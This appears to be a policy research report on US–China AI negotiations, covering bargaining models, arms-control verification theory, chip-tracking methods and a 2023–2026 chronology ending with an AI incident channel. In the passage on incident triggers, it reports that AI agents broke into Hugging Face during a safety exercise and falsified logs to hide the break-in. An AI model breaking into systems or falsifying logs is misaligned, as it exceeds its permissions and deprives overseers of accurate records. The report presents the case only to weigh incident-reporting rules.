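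The model is more useful for comparing kinds of agreement. It predicts that governments will bargain hardest over terms they expect to last a long time. Fearon contrasts the decades-long dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands with the quick deals governments make to stabilize a currency. At a discount rate of 10 percent, winning the better terms for three years is worth about a quarter as much as winning them forever. Governments might therefore agree sooner on a three-year incident channel than on a permanent one, unless they expect the three-year terms to become the starting point for the next agreement.

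### Deadlines

A deadline can stop both sides from waiting indefinitely, but only if they lose the agreement by missing it. Suppose that in the same example, at 10 percent, the offer disappears after one year. If only one side gives way in the last moments, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If both give way, they draw lots and get 50 each on average. If neither gives way, both get nothing.

Each side then gives way with 80 percent probability, and they lose the agreement 4 percent of the time. Allowing for the year's wait, each can expect about 43, slightly more than the 40 from the open-ended contest. The deadline helps on average, even though both sides wait a year and sometimes fail to agree.

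If both sides expect an extension, they lose almost nothing by missing the deadline, because they can go on as before. Holding out now yields 60 or 40, and giving way yields 50 or 40, so neither side gives way.

Deadlines have prompted concessions in some trade negotiations but not in others. Fearon notes that governments made the key concessions in the Kennedy Round only just before the US president's negotiating authority expired in 1967, when the administration had not asked Congress to extend it. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. A summit is also usually a weak deadline, because leaders can meet without an agreement and announce that the talks will continue.

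In negotiations among many countries, the risk of exclusion can press countries to agree, much as a deadline does. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act got stuck, France and Germany could credibly threaten to go ahead with a free trade area of their own. In talks about the risks of their own AI systems, the United States and China cannot replace each other with another country, so neither faces much of this pressure.

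### When power is shifting

So far we have assumed that the agreement on offer stays the same while the governments wait. But in a fast-moving AI race, either government may expect better or worse terms next year.

Suppose an agreement would limit the training of new models but leave two states, A and B, free to make chips. A makes more chips than B, so A will be much stronger in a year. B can keep up only by refusing the agreement and racing. With an agreement, the two states have 100 a year to divide. If they race, they stay level but each loses 10 a year, leaving them with 40 each.

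Over six years, ignoring discounting, B would get 240 from racing. If A gave B 45 a year throughout, B would get 270 and A 330, so both would be better off. But after the first year A will be strong enough to insist on 80 of every 100, leaving B with 20 a year. Even if A handed over the whole 100 in the first year, B would end up with only 200. B therefore races, although A may sincerely intend to keep its promise.

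The problem is less serious if the shift in power is small or brief. If B looked only two years ahead, it would get 80 by racing, and A could compensate B for the later loss by giving it a little more than 60 in the first year. In the six-year case, nothing A could give B in the first year would be enough.

The state that expects to gain strength may also prefer to wait. In a 1955 memo, US secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He argued that this gave the United States "its maximum bargaining power", which he didn't want to give up for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a case of holding out, because Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

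Whether this makes an AI leader more willing or less willing to accept limits depends on where it expects the gap to go.

| Expected change | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | Has reason to wait for better terms | Wants limits soon, but can't trust promises about how the leader will behave later |
| The gap narrows | Wants limits soon to preserve its lead, but fears the follower will later demand new terms | Has reason to refuse a freeze until it catches up |

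The leader may expect to pull away if AI systems speed up AI research, or to lose its advantage if the follower can quickly copy new methods. Both governments can also be too optimistic about their future strength. If A thinks its future strength will entitle it to 70 of the 100 and B thinks its own will entitle it to 50, no division will satisfy both.

Retaliation, the usual remedy for cheating, works badly here because, as Fearon points out, a state may no longer be able to punish its rival once the balance of power has changed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

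### Formal models of AI agreements

Several recent papers directly model the choice between racing and restraint. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the United States and China should both prefer that nobody build superintelligence if there is a non-negligible chance that building it would lead to war, loss of control or political collapse at home. Each would then only need to trust the other not to build it. The paper argues that a realistic commitment is unlikely to provide that trust when a state's survival is at stake.

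*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and calculates how bad the outcomes must be for each combination of choices to serve their interests. In the simpler model of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the most stable agreement is the one where breaking it first raises a state's chance of winning the race the least. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a state's incentives when it signs may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state.

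*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the gap between a leader and a follower changes during a pause. The follower starts six months behind, and both agree to stop improving their systems, but either could secretly start again. At first, the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

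But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. The follower's catch-up time drops to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. In older models of shifting power, one state usually gains visibly on the other, but here the visible gap doesn't change.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond in time. Monitoring must have about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating unprofitable. This requires more monitoring as the available time shrinks, and neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the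 pause.

An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring cost the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. If they are equal in capability as well, they can sustain one only if a cheater would need a secret lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

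The dates are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the main payoff values. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited out a three-year pause, the follower would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the model's most advanced level first.

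Greater danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier either. In a variant of Gan's model where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart the race isn't credible. An agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research. The countries in the model make one proposal and accept or refuse it, so the model shows when an agreement could hold but not how long they would negotiate.

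### Issue linkage

By linking two issues, states can reach an agreement that they could not reach on either issue alone. Suppose that a safety agreement would be worth 5 to state A and −2 to state B, and that looser chip controls would be worth −3 to A and 6 to B. B would reject the first proposal alone and A would reject the second, but the two together would leave A with a gain of 2 and B with a gain of 4.

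Linkage can also block an agreement that both sides already want. Suppose the safety agreement is worth 3 to A and 2 to B. B could accept it, but might also demand looser chip controls, which are worth 6 to B. A will agree to the package if it loses only 2 from loosening the controls, but will refuse if it loses 4.

B doesn't know which is true. If a refusal would end the talks, B should demand the package only if it thinks A is more than 25% likely to accept, since it would be risking a sure gain of 2 for a possible 8. If B could return to the safety agreement after a refusal, it would lose only some time by asking, so it would have reason to try even at worse odds. A demand with so little at risk can delay the safety agreement for a long time, even if B never intends to give the agreement up.

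A government may also delay agreement on one subject because it expects another to come up soon. If A thinks B will want a trade concession next year, it may hold back on safety now to exchange one for the other. International institutions that deal with many subjects make such exchanges easier, which Fearon counts as one way they can prevent stalemates.

### Talks that serve another purpose

Governments sometimes negotiate without much interest in reaching an agreement. They may want to learn about a rival, gain time, or build a reputation for being reasonable. Fred Iklé called such benefits "side effects" in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964).

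Fearon writes that Dulles, for example, was more interested in using arms control talks to win over public opinion than in reaching agreements. Dulles supported "Open Skies", the mutual aerial inspection plan that the United States proposed at Geneva in 1955, to relieve pressure from allies and the public while the country continued an arms race in which it was doing well.

Side effects can also slow down governments that do want an agreement. In the war of attrition above, the governments got nothing until they agreed. Suppose instead that each gets 2 a year from the talks themselves, in information and good publicity, until they sign. Each side then gives up only 2 a year by waiting, instead of 4, so at a discount rate of 10 percent the expected delay doubles from 2.5 years to 5. If the talks were worth 4 or more a year to each side, neither would ever have a reason to give way. The effect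 should be weaker for an incident channel, because officials would go on meeting after agreeing to it.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations differ most in what they imply about how a government would respond to a change in the talks.

The clearest evidence of why a government is stalling would be its response if the other side accepted its latest text unchanged. If it was holding out for better terms, it should sign, because it now has them. If it was negotiating for side effects rather than an agreement, it will probably find a new objection. If it fears a shift in power, it may also raise new objections, but these should concern how long the agreement lasts and what happens when circumstances change. If it has linked safety to chips, it should say that it is still waiting for an answer on chips.

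A major AI release that unexpectedly lets one country catch up provides another test, because it changes both governments' forecasts without changing the proposal under negotiation. If expectations about shifting power are causing the delay, one government should become more eager for limits and the other less eager. A government that was only holding out over the wording has no obvious reason to change its position. The test is imperfect because the release might also reveal private information about what a country's laboratories can do.

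Shortening the proposed agreement's duration should help if governments are fighting over terms that would bind them for decades. It should help less if one of them thinks the balance of power will change within months. If linkage to chip exports was the obstacle, a concession on exports should quickly lead to agreement on a safety text, provided the text was otherwise complete.

Private information should affect when states concede. In Fearon's version with hidden costs, the rate at which each state concedes starts at 2r and gradually falls towards r, because the states that most need an agreement concede early. In his version without private information, the rate stays constant. Distinguishing these patterns would take many comparable negotiations, and there is only one US–China AI dialogue, so internal records of what each government believed about the other's need for an agreement would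 be better evidence.

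## Theory: agreements that are hard to verify

In Gan's model of an AI pause, neither country will accept monitoring if the burden outweighs the value of the agreement. Inspectors' salaries are usually a small part of that burden, and the larger part is what the inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals other secrets, which the monitoring side could use in a war or arms race. Two states can therefore fail to reach an agreement that both of them want.

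### The condition for a deal

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for why arms control is rare, because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting the other side inspect. In their model, state B might arm, and state A might respond with war or its own build-up. B can stay closed, leaving A to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring.

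In a simplified example, suppose B would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 15 if A caught it. B then has no incentive to cheat once the chance of detection reaches 40 percent. A's own intelligence gives it a 10 percent chance of catching B, so inspections have to add 30 percentage points. But every 10 points they add also reveal secrets worth 2 to A if A drops the deal and uses them against B. If the deal is worth 5 to A, A would do better to take the secrets and leave once inspections add more than 25 points. B won't allow inspections beyond that level, so they can't add the 30 points needed to deter cheating.

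If inspections revealed half as much, they would be safe up to 60 percent, and the two states could agree on any level from 40 to 60 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. If better satellites raised A's own chance of detecting a violation to 40 percent, the states could instead make a closed deal, with no inspectors.

The full model runs over many periods. A closed deal is possible when

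δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight of the next period, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total saving from avoiding arming and conflict, G is what B gains by being armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of trying to arm. B complies if the reward it would lose, times the chance that its cheating is discovered, is at least its expected profit from cheating. An open deal raises τ, but it also requires that A not prefer to exploit what it sees.

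On this account, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could accept more monitoring until A was satisfied. Distrust would therefore block agreements only where inspection is dangerous.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown the United States how to get past his guards. On captured tapes, his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials read the obstruction as proof that Saddam had something to hide. A refusal to admit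 inspectors is thus weak evidence of cheating. Even a neutral inspectorate may not help, because a rival can infiltrate it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, often in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

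The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most useful case because the same two governments first failed to reach an agreement and then succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections at its own plants. In the second round, American officials asked for access to only one production site. They also devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

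Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. In two-level game terms, they had found that an agency was calling conditions unacceptable when it could accept them. But the second round also began after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and he wanted agreements for other reasons, so the change in inspections can't fully explain its success.

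Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a safer method of inspection would have prevented.

### Where AI falls

AI, unlike missiles, has many civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control, and rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on how cheaply it spreads.

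When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, monitors need to see more to verify an agreement. They also learn more that is unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used. Some technologies changed in one or both of these respects over time and are counted as more than one case, which brings the total to 29.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
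| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space weapons after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone", and space technology had moved into it by the late 1970s. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspection rules. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans had trouble finding a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon.

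Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But it is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors at a West German reactor could learn about German nuclear technology and very little about the German army.

The two studies share an author but explain the success of the 1970s missile limits differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles themselves had changed. Military rockets had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

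Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, and it does badly on every measure they use. Satellites can't see code. Companies and armed forces can train models on the same chips by the same methods, and converting a general model to military use may take little more than new instructions. AI is also spreading into every kind of military and commercial work, and an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing. Inspection could be riskier than it was for missiles, because a model is a file that an inspector with enough access could steal.

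This placement is a forecast. AI appears only in the article's conclusion, because the data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them, not technologies that merely improve other weapons. The dead zone has only five cases.

The forecast also concerns military AI, but a safety agreement might not need to distinguish military from civilian uses. It could cap the largest training runs for everyone. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to distinguish civilian trucks from military transport, but none wanted to give up trucks. A general cap on AI training has the same drawback of restricting civilian use, and its inspectors would still have to enter data centers full of secrets.

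### What inspectors could check now

The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on a general cap on large training runs, because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a checkable ban on dangerous development itself. Checking such a cap requires finding the chips and then establishing what they are being used for.

The location of a cooperative chip is the easiest thing to check. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype works on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing a version that uses its own servers. A US bill requiring location checks on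 exported chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But the bill is meant to stop smuggling, and China has an obvious reason to dislike a check that enforces American export controls through an American company.

New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. One firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough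 to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors to be enough at sites that a government declares, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. But they assess only technical feasibility. Their regime starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, which Coe and Vaynman expect a worried state to refuse.

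It is much harder to establish what a chip is computing without seeing the model or the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on these with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something. The other three use features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

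Metering computation on the chip itself is at an early stage, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays an assessment that no working prototype exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that enters or leaves a data center. The taps would record only a digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data for a confidential check and use the fingerprint to tell whether the operator had altered it. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The system is meant to do for data centers what the sensor did for INF, but it is so far only a design.

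Model evaluations test what a system can do. To rely on them, an inspector must know that the model under test is the one the company really uses, which depends on the unfinished methods above, and both governments must agree on what the results mean. Baker and colleagues warn that a model can meet a technical rule without being safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept, so looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either.

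Limits on research would be even harder to police, because people can come up with better training methods without a large building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such limits, but ranks them by informal judgment. Better training methods also weaken limits on computing power. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, those chips will eventually fit in a building that satellites miss.

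A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how far a government might have to go to make up for these gaps. If inspectors can't be sure what chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would have to keep checking that they stay off.

### Which agreements should come first

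If verification is the obstacle, governments should first agree on things that need little inspection. A statement of principles needs none, and a hotline needs almost none because either side can test it by calling.

Promises to warn another government about AI incidents can be verified only in some cases. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. The victim might detect the break-in itself, and would then know whether the other government had warned it. But if a model escapes control inside a laboratory and does no damage abroad, the other government may never learn that it was owed a warning. A US–China incident channel should therefore cover cross-border incidents before internal ones. It should also begin with short notices, because a full technical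 report could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Rules of conduct, such as a promise not to use AI against hospitals, should come next. Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behavior for technologies in the dead zone, because other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting code. A state can respond only after the damage is done, as they acknowledge, and this may be too late for the worst AI accidents.

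States will probably agree to limits on development last, starting with those that inspectors can check most easily. Governments will probably find it easier to declare their largest data centers than to prove what they train there, and restricting research will probably be hardest.

The two-level game also predicts that states will issue statements before they sign treaties, because statements need fewer people's consent. The predictions differ for promises that are easy to approve but hard to check, such as a joint statement by two presidents that neither country will train a model above a certain size. Such pledges should be fairly common if domestic approval is the main obstacle, but if verification is the main obstacle, they should be rare or set limits too high to restrict anyone.

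### Is verification an excuse?

A government that doesn't want a deal can always say it would be impossible to verify. The Soviet military's objections to inspection were partly of this kind. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question that comes before how to enforce an agreement. States have also signed agreements without inspections, which suggests that they can accept uncertainty when they want to.

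Many of those agreements were easier to check than they seem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where the victims would notice a violation. Governments relied on ordinary intelligence gathering to check the naval treaties and the Outer Space Treaty, and thought it was good enough. All of these agreements fit the idea of a closed deal.

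The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not fit Vaynman and Volpe's theory. It banned weapons that laboratories can make with the same equipment they use to make medicines, and it had no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe count it in their favor because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. That is too generous to the theory, because if both a missing agreement and a signed but flawed one support it, hardly any outcome in the "dead zone", where it expects agreements to fail, could count against it. The convention shows that poor verification doesn't always stop governments from signing.

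The difficulty of verifying an agreement may affect what states are willing to give up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so it had little to give up by joining. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons program. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures, but, as with the United States and biological weapons, neither seems eager to do what the agreement rules out. The convention is a poor guide to limits on frontier AI because both governments badly want to develop it.

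Verification doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russia has broken several arms control agreements, but American monitoring and timely responses helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage. A government that rejects an AI agreement because it can't find every small data center should be able to explain what a rival could achieve with one it missed.

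A government's willingness to fund verification research is another test of its sincerity. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A government that calls verification the main obstacle to an agreement but won't pay for work on that scale probably has some other objection. Agreeing to pay is weaker evidence of sincerity than refusing is of insincerity, because funding research is also a cheap way to put off a decision.

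## The official record of US–China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not got far enough in their AI talks to argue about inspectors. Since 2023 they have held two rounds of official talks on AI, in Geneva and New York, and their presidents have discussed it at five summits. Nearly all their agreements on AI came from the summits.

| Date | Meeting | Output | Next step announced | What followed |
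|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | Presidents, Woodside | Separate readouts | Official talks on AI | Geneva, six months later |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Separate readouts | Nothing with a date | No official round for 28 months |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Presidents, Lima | Matching statements on nuclear weapons | None | No AI talks for 18 months |
| May 2026 | Presidents, Beijing | Separate accounts | An intergovernmental dialogue, undated | New York, four months later |
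| 20 Sep 2026 | Officials, New York | Separate accounts | Another round | Unconfirmed by 4 December |
| 23–25 Sep 2026 | Presidents, Washington | An agreed incident channel | A round by or in November; the channel, undated | Round unconfirmed; channel still without public rules in mid-November |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Presidents, Shenzhen | Separate accounts | "Joint guardrails", undated | No details when Trump announced them |

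### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, that their officials should talk about the risks of AI. They set no date, but in January 2024 Biden's national security adviser and China's foreign minister agreed to hold the talks that spring, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May.

Each government's account of the Geneva talks mostly recorded its own complaints. Washington reported that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing reported that Chinese officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither account gave a date for a second round.

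After Geneva, the two governments had no dated next step to miss, so the next 28 months are hard to classify as a stall, though most people would call them one. The governments had avoided committing themselves, which may have been more deliberate than missing a deadline.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They issued no joint text, but both governments reported the agreement in nearly the same words, which gives it more weight than an ordinary pair of readouts. It is still the firmest statement the two have made to each other about AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed before May 2026.

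Trade became the main subject in the meantime. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and started a tariff war the next month. He and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to UDN's summary, the United States would lower tariffs, and China would buy soybeans again, keep exporting rare earths and act against the fentanyl trade. AI does not appear in that summary or in UDN's account of a later video call in which Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade with the United States, reviewed the truce.

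### Beijing and New York

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a "protocol" on best practices, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The Greek outlet Insider reported that they had already signed one, but it quoted Bessent as still planning it. China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The September readouts mention a dialogue and an incident channel, but no protocol.

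The first meeting did not take place for another four months. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about rumors that talks were only weeks away. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. They spent several hours on AI, tariffs and critical minerals, according to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, which doesn't specify how much of that time went to AI. Bessent called the talks very successful and said the United States had proposed an AI notification system that would cover national security incidents, because the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other.

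China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) named AI in its headline, but its summary called the meeting "consultations on economic and trade issues". The Chinese commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under a trade mechanism then in its eighth round, which left out the Geneva talks held under Biden. Bessent had also left them out in May, when he said that the two AI superpowers were "going to start talking". Both governments seem to have preferred starting a new series to holding a second round of the Geneva talks.

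### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, and Xinhua published its report the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
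| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "the next round to be held in November" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The passages are so alike that the negotiators probably agreed on a text, which each government then edited. On the scale of outputs, this counts as an agreed channel, one step above anything the two governments had reached bilaterally.

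The more visible difference is over the name. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". A Chinese statement quoted by Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording Washington had chosen. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did so two days later when he said that China was ready to continue the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua. He also called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The disagreement probably does no harm, but it shows that a White House statement about what "both sides" agreed can go further than Beijing would.

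The wording of the date matters more in practice, because a meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". "Exchange" is also looser than "round". The Korea Times took "exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case Washington could keep its promise without sending a delegation.

Trump's remarks on the Saturday were less favorable to cooperation than his government's fact sheet. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An incident channel requires some openness from a government, so anyone designing this one would have to know how much Trump would tolerate.

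### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the summit, adding that it was also unclear what a notification would contain. By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes.

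Specialists who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo was thinking of a break-in by an AI agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behavior during research.

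The choice of trigger would have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the agents had reached computers in either country, even if nobody was hurt. If the governments required harm on the scale of a closed hospital, Washington might not have had to. A channel for all unexpected behavior in research would cover this case and many smaller ones, including some that companies would rather keep private.

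Bessent's description fits deliberate attacks poorly, because a government that had launched one would be unlikely to send a prompt warning about it. The victim could still use the channel to ask whether the attack was intended, but the channel would then need rules for questions as well as warnings.

Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an official might learn about an accident from the news, which the other country could also read. He also expects the channel to need its own technical staff. Sisson said word of an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders, which implies at least two levels of urgency.

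The public statements also leave out what happens after an alert. The recipient might have to acknowledge it, or might be entitled to ask for logs or an explanation. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A right to logs would test that protection immediately, but without a right to any further information, Beijing couldn't check an alert it received.

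### Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described his hopes in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to compare tests of advanced models and exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said there should be no illusions about the two countries' differences.

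Public accounts of the meeting vary. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke in general terms about security risks and human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe their content or give a timetable. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the phrase needs better support.

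Bessent's claim that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions narrowed during a single interview. According to Reuters quotations in The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but a general could satisfy the last by approving an offensive and leaving every later choice to software. Centrum.cz raised the same doubt about whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes.

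In 2024 both governments published the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, but in 2026 neither put the broader military pledge in writing. They could agree on some text at Shenzhen, since on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That sentence is decades old, though, and a new rule on military AI would have needed drafting. Beijing may have objected to the rule, or nobody may have tried to write it down. The nuclear pledge from Lima therefore remains the best-documented US–China commitment on military AI.

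### Did the November round take place?

Only UDN gave an exact date for the next round. It reported that both sides had formally confirmed 27 November, and that their teams were meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. If so, it is odd that three days beforehand Caixin still gave only the month.

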